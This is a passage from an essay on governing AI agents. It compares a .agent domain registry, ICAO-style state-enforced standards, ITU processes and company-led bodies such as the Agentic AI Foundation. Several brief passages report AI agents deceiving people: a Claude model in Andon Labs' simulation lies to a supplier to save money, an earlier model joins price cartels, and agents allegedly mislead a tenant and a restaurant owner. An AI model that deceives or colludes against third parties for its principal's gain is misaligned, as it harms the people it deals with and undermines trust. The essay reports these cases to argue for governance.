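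Agent Community could still beat richer rivals, because ICANN gives priority to applicants that represent a genuine community. A panel from the consultancy Analysys Mason will mark such applications out of 16, and 12 is enough to win. Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle* sets out how the points divide:

| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| How well established the community is | 6 |
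| How closely the name matches the community | 4 |
| Endorsement by the community | 4 |
| Registration policies | 2 |

An applicant could therefore reach 12 points without earning any for its registration policies, which matter most to third parties. Agent Community may have difficulty showing that the name matches its community, since travel agents and estate agents might also think of themselves as agents.

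If no community applicant scores at least 12 points and several applicants remain, ICANN will hold an auction. It has banned private deals in which one applicant pays another to withdraw. Dyson concedes that Agent Community could not afford to win an auction. It needs at least $500,000 just to apply, including ICANN's $227,000 fee. OpenAI, Meta or Google could afford to win. The winner would write the registration rules for its competitors' agents as well as its own, within whatever limits ICANN's contract set.

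ICANN has not yet approved any application in this round. On 17 November it confirmed which ones would go forward. Its revised figures show 1,606 applications, 705 of which compete with at least one other (EconoTimes: *ICANN Sets March 16 Deadline for 2026 Domain Application Comments*, 2026). Anyone with an ICANN account can comment, and evaluators will consider comments that arrive by 16 March 2027. Governments have until the same date to issue early warnings about applications. ICANN expects to draw lots for the order of processing in the first half of 2027, and Nemethi expects the community evaluation to take place that year too.

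### The disclosure rule under .agent

Suppose Agent Community wins and wants to adopt the disclosure rule. Its members would draft the rule in open working groups, and ICANN would have to approve it before it became part of the registry's contract. The registry would investigate complaints and could suspend the names of those who broke the rule. It would also need ICANN's agreement to change a commitment in the contract later.

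The registry could easily collect the name of a person or company answerable for each agent. It is less clear whether a third party would learn that name. Agent Community's *Frequently Asked Questions* says in one answer that people could tell who is accountable for an agent "just by looking at the name", but in another that a verified name would prove that an accountable party exists without necessarily revealing who it is at first contact. Nemethi defends keeping identities private until there is a genuine need for them, which would protect the woman hiding from her ex-husband. But the disclosure rule requires a name on request, so the registry would have to make operators supply one, perhaps the name of the company running the agent.

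A .agent address would also help with the other half of the rule. A supplier who got an email from sales@acme.agent would know that it probably came from an AI agent. Making the agent tell the truth in conversation is harder, because ICANN may not regulate content. In 2024 its board decided that contracts from this round should not include commitments that restrict content. A duty to name a responsible company seems to be allowed, because it is a condition of registration, but a duty to answer "are you a bot?" truthfully might count as a restriction on content. The registry could still put that duty in its own terms, but ICANN probably couldn't make the registry keep enforcing them.

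Suspending a domain name would be a weak penalty for some agents. If the bot that phoned Dave Strauss had belonged to the holder of tables.agent and had lied to him, Strauss could have complained and the registry could have suspended the name. The operator would have lost its website and email addresses under that name, but the bot could have kept phoning restaurants, because a phone call doesn't need a domain name.

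The registry would miss many other agents. An agent can work from a .com address, which Verisign will provide without asking whether the holder uses AI, or from a .ai address, which belongs to the Caribbean island of Anguilla. It can act through its principal's email account. It can even have a name ending in .agent that ICANN has no record of. Headless Domains, which opened sales to the public this year, advertises such names on a separate system in its press release *agent Launches Today* (2026). If ICANN adds .agent to the root zone, two operators could hold the same name.

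Registration would be voluntary, so the agents most likely to deceive people would be the least likely to register. Dyson accepts that the registry would not deal with every danger from agents and sees it as a working example for honest operators. Agent Community hopes to extend its checks to holders of any domain name. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an engineering proposal posted on the IETF's site, would go further and copy ICANN's whole chain for agents themselves. A governance authority would set policy, registry operators would keep databases of agent identities, and registrars would issue credentials that email providers and other services could check.

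That would give agents a reason to register only if enough services turned away agents without credentials. A company has to sign ICANN's contract to sell .com names, but an agent can email a landlord or phone a restaurant without a .agent name.

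## The case for minimum standards enforced by each state: ICAO

The operator of an AI agent is bound by the law of the country it operates in, even if it declines to register a .agent name. ICAO works through national law. Its 193 member states agree on minimum rules for civil aircraft, and each state enforces them on its own airlines and on foreign airlines that fly there.

The best reason to copy ICAO is that even rival countries follow its rules. When a Chinese airliner lands in Los Angeles, the American authorities accept its pilots' Chinese licences because China licenses pilots to at least ICAO's minimum. China's civil aviation law accepts foreign licences on the same condition, as Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which proposes regulating AI in a similar way. Each government meets the common standards because it wants its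 airlines to fly to the other's cities. The two governments disagree about a great deal in AI, but companies in both countries want customers abroad. If a country's agents could operate abroad only when its government enforced a minimum set of rules, each government would have a selfish reason to enforce them.

### Access in return for minimum standards

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), in just over a month. Article 1 recognises every state's complete sovereignty over its airspace. An airline needs a state's permission to run scheduled flights there under Article 6, and a pilotless aircraft needs special authorisation under Article 8. An airline that wants to fly to thirty countries therefore needs thirty governments to accept that it is safe, and common standards save it from having to pass thirty different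 tests.

In Article 37, the states agree to seek the "highest practicable degree of uniformity" in their rules and give ICAO the job of adopting standards on subjects including the rules of the air, crew licensing, airworthiness and aircraft registration. ICAO also issues recommended practices, which are only advice.

Specialists do most of the drafting. The Council, ICAO's governing body of 36 states, refers a problem to the Air Navigation Commission, according to David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz's chapter on ICAO in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). The commission has 19 members, whom states nominate and the Council appoints, and 17 technical panels on subjects such as dangerous goods and remotely piloted aircraft. The panels' experts are supposed to give technical advice, not speak for their governments. Heffernan and Schwartz think this makes the work less political, though never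 entirely apolitical.

Article 90 sets out how a draft becomes a rule. Two-thirds of the Council, or 24 states, must vote for it. ICAO then sends it to every member state. It takes effect within three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of members object, which today means 97 states. A state that stays silent counts as agreeing, and national parliaments don't have to ratify the rule.

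A state can depart from a standard it dislikes. Suppose a country lets pilots fly with a less thorough medical examination than the standard requires. Under Article 38, it may keep its own rule without anyone's permission, but it must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, and ICAO must tell every other state.

A country whose licensing requirements fall below the international minimum limits where its own pilots can fly. Article 33 obliges other states to recognise its licences and airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them meet or exceed that minimum. Under Articles 39 and 40, the country must also write the shortfall on each pilot's licence, and those pilots can then fly abroad only with the permission of each state they enter. Heffernan and Schwartz argue that a state which has filed a difference therefore has a motive to bring its rules into line eventually.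 States have left these rules unchanged for decades. Articles 12, 33, 37, 38 and 90 are not among those listed as amended in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

### One rulebook over the high seas

ICAO's rules for flight over the high seas come closer than any other arrangement to a single rulebook that binds everyone. A pilot over France follows French rules, which may differ from ICAO's. Over the high seas no state has its own rules to apply, and under Article 12 the rules in force are those "established under this Convention". Differences that a government has filed with ICAO do not apply there. Twenty-four Council members can therefore change the rules of flight over the oceans for every member's civil aircraft, if fewer than 97 states object.

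ICAO relies on states to enforce its rules because it has no police force of its own. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention requires each state to make sure that aircraft carrying its nationality mark obey the rules wherever they fly, including over the Atlantic, and to prosecute people who break them.

States could accept a common rule over the oceans because none of them had to give up its own law there. AI agents have no equivalent of the high seas. If an agent run from Singapore phones a restaurant in London, both countries can claim authority over the call. A treaty could treat cross-border calls like the high seas, applying one common rule to them and leaving domestic calls to national law. But the British government would have to let an international rule govern a call answered in London, which is a bigger concession than Article 12 requires.

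The Convention also has a large exemption. Under Article 3, it applies only to civil aircraft, not to those used in military, customs and police services. AI law has a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, most clearly in the EU's AI Act. If a rulebook for agents had the same exemption, an intelligence service's agent could pass as human without breaking the rules.

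### Audits and penalties

ICAO audits its member states because a government could promise to follow its standards and then neglect them. Its auditors have collected data on 187 states since 1999, according to *USOAP Insight* (2026), the newsletter of ICAO's safety audit programme. They ask standard questions in eight areas, including legislation, pilot licensing and accident investigation. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors find its implementation satisfactory, according to the South African law firm Deneys. Anyone can look up a country's results in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare them with those of other countries.

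ICAO reported in July 2026 that the world average score had reached 69 per cent in 2025. It had earlier set a target for every state to reach 75 per cent by 2024, 85 per cent by 2026 and 95 per cent by 2030. South Africa's preliminary score of 95.12 per cent in April 2026 placed it eighth in the world, so very few states already meet the 2030 target. The average for Africa is 62.2 per cent, and three African states have a "significant safety concern", meaning that ICAO doubts their ability to supervise aviation properly.

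States do much better at passing laws than at acting on them. AFRAA's *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026), a presentation by the African airlines' association, puts Africa's average at 76.7 per cent for basic aviation legislation and 37.7 per cent for resolving known safety problems. ICAO also counts resolving known problems among the greatest weaknesses worldwide. States would probably adopt the disclosure rule more readily than they enforce it, because a parliament can copy a sentence about AI agents into law long before the country has anyone to answer complaints.

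Audit results can also become outdated. ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025 and postponed seven. At that rate, auditing every state once would take about nine years. Serkan Simitcioglu, a senior official in the programme, told the newsletter that ICAO should consider a time limit on results. An audit of a country's AI regulator would be nearly useless after nine years.

Flying is very safe despite this. Airlines had 85 accidents in 38 million flights in 2025, four of them fatal. This is partly because the scores measure governments' ability to supervise airlines, and airlines have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes. Trager and colleagues also attribute much of the safety to a wider network of national regulators, regional bodies, airports and the airlines' trade association. An AI rulebook could reach 69 per cent on a similar audit and still leave third parties much less safe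 than air passengers, because a company may profit when its agent lies.

The Convention's own penalties are narrow. If two states can't settle a dispute about the rules, the Council can decide it, subject to appeal. Article 87 then requires every state to close its airspace to an airline that defies the final decision, and a state in default loses its votes under Article 88. Heffernan and Schwartz report that states rarely bring disputes to ICAO, which decides even fewer.

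The penalties that governments fear come from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's did not. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add any, and US airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. The FAA lifted the restrictions in September 2023, after giving Mexico's regulator technical help. The European Union instead bans individual airlines with serious safety deficiencies.

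The American penalty punishes a country's airlines, including well-run ones, for the failings of its regulator, which gives them a strong reason to press their government to fix those failings. The penalty's force depends on the size of the American market. A small country that closed its airports to American airlines would mostly hurt itself. Large markets acting at about the same time can still put pressure on a leading power over its products. In March 2019, after two crashes, China and the European Union grounded Boeing's 737 MAX before the FAA did.

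Audits can lead to improvement as well as punishment. Nigeria's audit score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026 after its authorities worked through an ICAO-approved corrective plan, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave individual companies to national regulators. To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

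These import bans would give AI the closed border that aviation has had since 1944. Today an agent can usually phone a restaurant in another country without its operator asking that country's government for permission. The government would have to pass a law before it could deny access. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

Leaving the oversight of companies to national regulators would help protect trade secrets. The United States would probably not let international inspectors, some perhaps from China, examine how its leading companies train their models. Under this plan, the inspectors would examine the American regulator instead. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

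In the strictest version, a country would have to ban imports from uncertified countries to keep its own certificate. Governments often leave a rule-breaker alone because punishment is burdensome and each would rather another did it. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with the rule-breaker would risk its own access, so punishment would be the default. Trager and colleagues concede that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow and the scheme could collapse.

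The plan mainly addresses dangerous models. Its sample standards would require licences for the most powerful models, the companies that train them and large data centres. The standards do not cover how an agent should treat a supplier or a tenant, although Trager and colleagues think the approach could apply beyond frontier AI. They also admit that ICAO had an advantage, because the major powers want much the same things from aviation but have less in common on AI. Some of these powers might use the monitoring to learn about their rivals' best models.

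Later writers have been cautious about the analogy. *Global Governance*, the collection that includes Heffernan and Schwartz's chapter, comes from a company that sells AI and employed two of the proposal's co-authors. The political scientist Julia Morse suggests in it that common standards with outside enforcement, as in aviation, could suit AI if the risks are clear but some states seem likely to ignore the rules. She adds that the enforcers must have clear incentives to punish violations. The United States could restrict Mexican airlines with modest disruption because its passengers had other ways to fly. A government whose hospitals and banks ran on American models would suffer far more from cutting them off.

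*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, warns that people who draw analogies with organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules or sign non-binding agreements. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would partly avoid this problem, because a few like-minded governments could set it up without a treaty and attach their own trade rules to its certificates. At first, though, such a small group could not claim to have written rules for everyone.

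### The disclosure rule as an annex

Suppose governments created an AI body with ICAO's voting rules and asked it for an annex on agents. A panel of experts would draft the annex. The disclosure rule would be a standard, and a recommended practice might add that an agent should answer in the language of the person asking. A council of 36 states could adopt the annex with 24 votes, and developers would have no vote. No single government could veto the text, but 13 council members could block it by withholding their support.

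Aircraft have followed something like the disclosure rule since 1944. Article 20 requires every aircraft on an international flight to display its nationality and registration marks, and Article 21 requires a state to tell any other state, on request, who owns an aircraft on its register. An agent could likewise name the company running it, while its home country's regulator kept a record of the principal. The woman hiding from her ex-husband could then use an agent to phone landlords without telling them who she was.

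If the bot that phoned Dave Strauss had denied being a bot, he could have complained to a British regulator. The regulator would trace the call to, say, a company in Brazil and ask its Brazilian counterpart to act. Brazil could fine the company or withdraw its licence, which would stop the phone calls as well as the website. If Brazil repeatedly ignored complaints, auditors would record the failure, and Britain could let existing Brazilian agents continue but refuse new ones, as the FAA did with Mexico.

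That is a stronger threat than the IETF or ICANN could make, and it applies whether or not the company has volunteered for anything. But carrying it out requires tracing the call. Airliners are too big to hide and air traffic controllers can see them on radar, whereas someone could run a copied model almost anywhere and have it call from a new number each day.

A government could also file a difference. For example, it might require agents to disclose that they are AI but let them withhold the company's name, and British restaurants would at least have official notice of this. The country would face consequences only if Britain and others turned its agents away. The council could extend the annex to calls between two agents by the same two-thirds vote, but each state would then have to change its own law, which could take much longer.

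### Rules without crashes

Governments had long experience with aviation treaties before the Chicago Convention, which replaced agreements signed in Paris in 1919 and Havana in 1928. Critics of the analogy point out that aviation's rules grew out of decades of accidents and a shared wish to avoid them, and ICAO still credits progress partly to lessons from accidents. But states agreed on a system before mass air travel, and most of the standards came after the treaty. A body for AI agents could likewise start with a procedure and one mild rule.

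The shared wish for safety is harder to replace. When an airliner crashes, its pilots may die, and the airline, the manufacturer and the country that certified it all suffer. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier and saved its principal 35 cents on every soda. The lie harmed only the supplier, and a government might be happy for its companies to gain at the expense of foreigners.

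ICAO has written some rules for harms of that kind. Its noise standards protect people who live near airports, most of whom are not on the plane, and the FAA applies them to new types of jet. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, also gets countries to follow its rules without crashes to prompt them. Trager and colleagues cite its finding that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, but caution that the effect on money laundering is hard to measure. Those countries had a strong motive to comply, because banks elsewhere charge more and take longer to deal with clients from countries on the task force's public lists. The need for market access can therefore lead governments to adopt rules they would not have chosen for safety's sake.

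ICAO has had more trouble when a rule burdens some states more than others. Its scheme for offsetting airlines' carbon emissions came after the EU lost patience and tried to charge foreign airlines under its own system. According to Heffernan and Schwartz in 2024, China and Russia would not join the voluntary phase, which runs to the end of 2026, and argued that the targets were unfair to developing countries. Rules on agents could similarly divide states whose companies sell agents from those whose citizens mostly receive the agents' calls.

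Crashes also leave evidence. Article 26 requires the state where a serious accident happens to hold an inquiry, and the aircraft's home state may send observers. Even so, 256 Business News' *Africa's aviation safety improves in 2025* reports that states completed only 63 per cent of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 in line with their obligations, and 19 per cent in Africa. An AI agent's lie can leave less evidence than a crash. Laura Mack had emails to show a court, but a restaurant owner who took a phone call from an agent may have no record of what it said, and no treaty requires a government to find out.

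## The case for a forum of all governments: the ITU

When the ITU writes a treaty, each of its 194 member states can vote, and Zambia's vote counts as much as that of the United States or China. A body with ICAO's voting rules, by contrast, could adopt a rule on AI agents with 24 votes, and most countries could only object afterwards.

Suppose AI agents from abroad start phoning shopkeepers in Lusaka and lying to them about prices. Zambia has no leading AI developer for the shopkeepers to complain to. An IETF working group would have to answer the shopkeepers' objections, but only if one of them could follow a technical mailing list in English for a year or two. They could, however, complain to their government, which already licenses the phone companies that carry the calls.

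How much honesty an agent owes a stranger is also a political choice, and engineers have no special right to make it. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall similarly argue that scientists should supply the evidence but cannot settle political questions alone. Both took part in the UN's advisory body on AI. They expect many states to import rules without having a say in making them.

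Chesterman and Hall want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and help governments build up their regulators, but it would not license every model. They praise the UN because every country has a seat there, but their agency could start as a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and companies, so it might not represent Zambia in its first years either. They accept starting without every country because waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis, and they don't want the United States or China to be able to delay the agency's start.

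Giving every state a vote also does not ensure that every person is represented. Some governments would like a disclosure rule mainly so they could identify who was behind an agent that criticised them.

### Why the radio treaty holds

The ITU's Radio Regulations are a treaty that divides radio frequencies among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites. Governments revise it at a conference every three or four years. A government that wants to launch a communications satellite first files the frequencies and orbit with the ITU. Governments whose satellites might suffer interference can then negotiate changes. Once the governments agree, the ITU enters the satellite in its master register, and later satellites must not interfere with it.

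States mostly obey because interference usually hurts the offender too. If two neighbouring countries broadcast on the same frequency, listeners on both sides of the border hear noise. A state that ignored other countries' entries in the register could hardly expect them to respect its own. When disputes arise, a 12-member Radio Regulations Board interprets the treaty. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the board's decisions affect billions of dollars' worth of commercial and military infrastructure.

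The treaty works much less well against a state that wants to cause interference. In 2024 the board called on Russia to stop interfering with several European countries' satellites, but it cannot fine anyone. Two years later, the EU was still worried about interference with satellite navigation that endangers aircraft and ships, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026). An AI agent that lies to benefit its principal is more like a state that interferes deliberately than a broadcaster that does so through carelessness.

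### Two ways to approve a Recommendation

Phone companies follow many of the ITU's voluntary Recommendations because their networks have to connect. One Recommendation sets the format of international telephone numbers. Study groups of governments, companies and universities draft the Recommendations, which can be approved in two ways.

The ITU's quicker approval route, the Alternative Approval Process, is for purely technical texts. Once a study group "consents" to a draft, the ITU publishes it for four weeks. If nobody makes a substantial comment, it becomes a Recommendation. If someone does, either the editors revise the draft and members get three more weeks to review it, or the study group considers it at its next meeting, where at least two member states must object to stop it.

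The Traditional Approval Process is for texts with policy or regulatory implications. The study group "determines" that a draft is ready, and the ITU then consults all member states. At least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider the draft for approval. At the meeting that follows, a single member state can block approval.

The study group on signalling, the messages that set up phone calls, used both routes when it met in July 2026. According to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 14-22 July 2026)* (2026), the group consented to 17 drafts and determined two. After consulting governments, it did not approve another text, on a global registry of the identity numbers built into mobile phones. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to register AI agents worldwide this way. The Lusaka shopkeepers' government has a say in the drafting only if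 it can afford to send somebody. The meeting drew 196 delegates from 42 countries, fewer than a quarter of the ITU's members, and two of the group's vice-chairs, from Kenya and Rwanda, did not attend.

The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in development. One study group is working on how agents communicate and collaborate, and another on security threats, trust frameworks and identity management for agents. The signalling group is developing digital certificates intended to help phone networks combat robocalls and faked caller numbers. This work concerns formats, identities and security, and the report lists no project on what an agent may say to a person who answers the phone.

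### Dubai, 2012

In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 ITU treaty on how phone companies connect international calls and pay one another for them. By then, many calls had moved to the internet, which the treaty did not mention.

Russia wanted the new version to give governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, which would have put states in charge of ICANN's work. A draft along these lines, backed by China, Saudi Arabia and others, leaked during the conference, and its sponsors withdrew it. European phone companies had proposed that firms such as Google pay the networks that deliver their traffic, but that proposal also failed. Other proposals dealt with spam and network security. The U.S. House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 against ITU control of the internet during the conference.

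The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. In the early hours of 13 December the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for "the feel of the room" on a non-binding resolution. It said all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance and invited the ITU to do more in that field. Delegates held up their country placards, and Al Ghanim saw a majority in favour and declared the resolution adopted. When Spain's delegate asked whether that had been a vote, Al Ghanim said it had not.

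African states wanted the treaty's preamble to recognise every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services. Sudan and Cuba had complained that American sanctions cut them off from online services. That evening Iran asked for a vote, and the clause passed clearly, by 77 to 33 with eight abstentions. Terry Kramer, the head of the US delegation, then announced that the United States could not sign the treaty.

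On 14 December, 89 states signed and 55 refused or put off a decision. The United States, Canada, Japan, the members of the EU, India and Kenya did not sign. Brazil and South Korea, both democracies, signed along with Russia and China.

Kramer argued that the treaty should not deal with the internet at all. He objected to the spam clause in particular, because identifying spam requires judging a message's content, and a government allowed to do that could go on to censor political speech. Supporters replied that the treaty's first article excluded content and that only the attached resolution mentioned the internet. They also thought poorer countries would gain from clauses on clearer roaming prices and on connections for landlocked states. Many of them found it hard to accept criticism of government control from the United States, which still supervised ICANN at the time.

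The spam clause is the closest the ITU has come to a rule on sending people automated messages. It only asked states to "endeavour" to limit bulk unsolicited messages, but it was one reason dozens of governments did not sign the new regulations. Those regulations took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted them, and the others still apply the 1988 version.

### From New IP to Doha

In September 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, supported by state-owned phone companies and a Chinese ministry, proposed that the ITU begin designing a "New IP" to succeed the internet's core protocols. Huawei argued that the existing protocols could not guarantee the delivery times needed for remote surgery or holograms. Critics feared that the new design would help network operators identify users and cut them off. The IETF replied in 2020 that engineers could adapt the existing protocols and that a second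 set would make it harder for networks to work together. New IP never won consensus at the ITU, although similar ideas came back under other names.

In 2022 the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin was elected secretary-general of the ITU, beating a Russian former Huawei executive by 139 votes to 25. The next Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years to set the ITU's agenda, opened in Doha on 9 November 2026 with the dispute from Dubai still unsettled. Two days earlier a group of African countries had filed a proposal to change how the ITU reviews the telecommunication regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have reopened treaty negotiations or ended the review. The EU opposed both a new treaty conference and any substantial revision. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU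 Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned against giving the ITU authority over work that multistakeholder bodies already do well.

The United States also wanted to limit what the ITU does on AI. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski described an American proposal to rewrite the ITU's 2022 resolution on AI, which the United States had helped to draft. The proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

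The conference closed on 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. According to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, the states agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. Those priorities do not mention regulation or ethics, but that alone does not show that the American ban passed.

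The outcome on the telecommunication regulations is not public either. A new treaty conference is not among the announced priorities, but CircleID notes that the ITU's closing announcement does not explain how states resolved the dispute. The ITU still restricts the provisional Final Acts, which 158 governments signed in Doha, to authorised users. The IETF, by contrast, has published the minutes of its session on agents, including who objected to what.

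The 158 signatures were easier to get than Dubai's 89, because a Plenipotentiary Conference mostly elects officials and adopts resolutions about the ITU's own work. Alexander, who managed the handover of ICANN for the US government, thinks the open battles over the internet are fading and that her side has largely won. Bogdan-Martin ran for re-election unopposed, and the other four top posts went to candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. The Estonian unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, so nobody from Africa now holds a top post.

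### Forums that only discuss

The UN also has a newer forum for governments to discuss AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ITU helping to run it, and it meets again in New York in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told an audience in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and that the Dialogue provides one, according to internet-policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (DENIC, 2026). The United States rejects the Dialogue and had earlier voted against the 40-member scientific panel that reports to it. AP (2026) reported that only Paraguay also voted against the panel.

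The Dialogue exists to share experience and discuss cooperation, and it cannot adopt rules. Neither can the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and civil society, which the General Assembly made permanent in December 2025. *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar, 2026) sees this as a strength. It argues that the UN did well not to seek a global internet treaty, and that it should encourage participation in AI standards work without trying to govern that work. It also concedes that critics have long faulted the UN's internet process for producing few tangible results. Either forum could help Zambia find allies for the disclosure rule, but they would have to take the rule to another body to get it adopted.

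China has meanwhile set up a separate body for governments, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, it had 38 members by the end of August, including Russia, Brazil and South Africa. DENIC reports that no Western state has joined and that the organisation's treaty gives companies and civil society no role. If governments divide their efforts among rival organisations, none will have the universal membership that makes the ITU attractive.

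### The disclosure rule at the ITU

Zambia could propose the disclosure rule to a study group as a Recommendation. A duty to tell the truth and name an answerable company clearly has regulatory implications, so the draft would have to take the traditional route, where one government can block it. The United States might well do that. In February 2026 Arielle Roth, the American official in charge of telecommunications policy, promised to fight any ITU move to become an internet regulator (Convergencia Latina, *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator*, 2026).

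Zambia would have a better chance if it split the rule in two. The study group could write a technical standard for a signed marker, sent as a call is set up, that identifies the caller as an AI agent and names the company running it. If members accepted that this was purely technical, it could take the quicker route, where a lone objector could not block it. Each government would then decide whether to make the marker compulsory. Britain could write it into the conditions its phone companies have to meet, and Dave Strauss would see "AI agent" on his screen before he picked up.

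A regulator could put pressure on phone companies, because they know who their customers are and can disconnect them. But an operator could leave the marker off and have its agent deny being a bot. The phone company would then have to listen to the call to catch the lie, which is close to what Kramer objected to in the spam clause. The marker also wouldn't cover agents that use email, as the one in Laura Mack's case allegedly did.

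A treaty could make the whole rule binding, but governments would first have to agree to hold another conference like the one in Dubai. A majority there could adopt the disclosure rule over American or Chinese objections. The treaty would bind only the states that accepted it, and each would need its own law to reach companies. The ITU has no equivalent of ICAO's audits to check whether those states enforced the rule. If the United States stayed out, as it did in 2012, the treaty would not require the American government to police the companies behind many of the calls.

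Changing the rule later would also be slow. Engineers could revise the marker within months to cover calls between two agents, but changing the treaty would require another conference. States that disliked the result could keep to the old text, as many have done with the 1988 regulations.

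## The case for companies and leading governments writing the rules first

Anthropic could train its next model to follow a new rule long before governments agreed to hold a treaty conference about it. In Andon Labs' tests, Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels and its successor did not. No outside body had to vote on that change, and it reached Anthropic's customers in every country at once.

Developers also know more about their agents than an outside drafting panel would. For example, models often get prices wrong, so anyone who bans false quotes has to decide whether an unintentional error counts as a breach. A developer can test a draft rule on the model and see what goes wrong.

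A handful of companies build the leading models, so an agreement among them would cover many of the agents now in use. If a few large governments backed it, companies elsewhere might follow it to sell to the same customers. Many supporters of this route think a world body would arrive too late to write the first rules, though not all of them oppose creating one.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

The best evidence that others will follow a few companies is the spread of MCP, the protocol that lets agents use outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and its rival OpenAI adopted it four months later. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, by February 2026. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

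In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. OpenAI and the payments company Block also donated projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) called itself a "neutral, open foundation" at its launch. Google's messaging protocol, A2A, moved there in August 2026.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members in February, including JPMorgan Chase and Huawei. The United States has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019, but Huawei still paid to join a foundation led by American companies. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* quotes Mazin Gilbert, the Agentic AI Foundation's director, as saying that organisations are choosing open standards because "fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale".

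Most members get little say for their money. The table combines the dues the Agentic AI Foundation lists for companies not already in the Linux Foundation with the seats Bucknall and colleagues describe.

| Tier | Dues | Governing Board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight) | $370,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $220,000 | One seat shared by all | None |
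| Silver | $10,000 to $95,000, by number of employees | None | None |

Platinum membership is capped at eight companies. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the launch, so no other company can buy one. For the first three years, the founding donors, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, can each veto a higher cap, charter changes, new policies and new projects. Bucknall and colleagues found neither the cap nor this veto in two similar Linux Foundation bodies, both of which also give silver members some board seats.

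Even fewer people control MCP itself. Its two lead maintainers, appointed for life, have ultimate authority, and six core maintainers make the technical decisions. All of them work for platinum members. Only the two leads can propose changes to how MCP is governed, and nobody can remove them. PyTorch, another AI software project, also has a leader for life, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person.

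Defenders of this arrangement can reply that a protocol growing so fast needs a small leadership to keep its design coherent. The failure of OSI's large committees supports them. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a small group might also fix security problems faster, but point out that only the three-year veto has an end date, so nothing obliges the leaders to share power once growth slows. They do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. Dissatisfied developers could copy the open code and start a rival, though many of the companies that might back one already belong to the foundation.

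The argument for letting a small group lead is stronger for data formats than for rules about how agents treat people. Software companies that dislike MCP can at least try to avoid it, but Laura Mack did not choose the software that allegedly wrote to her about her rent.

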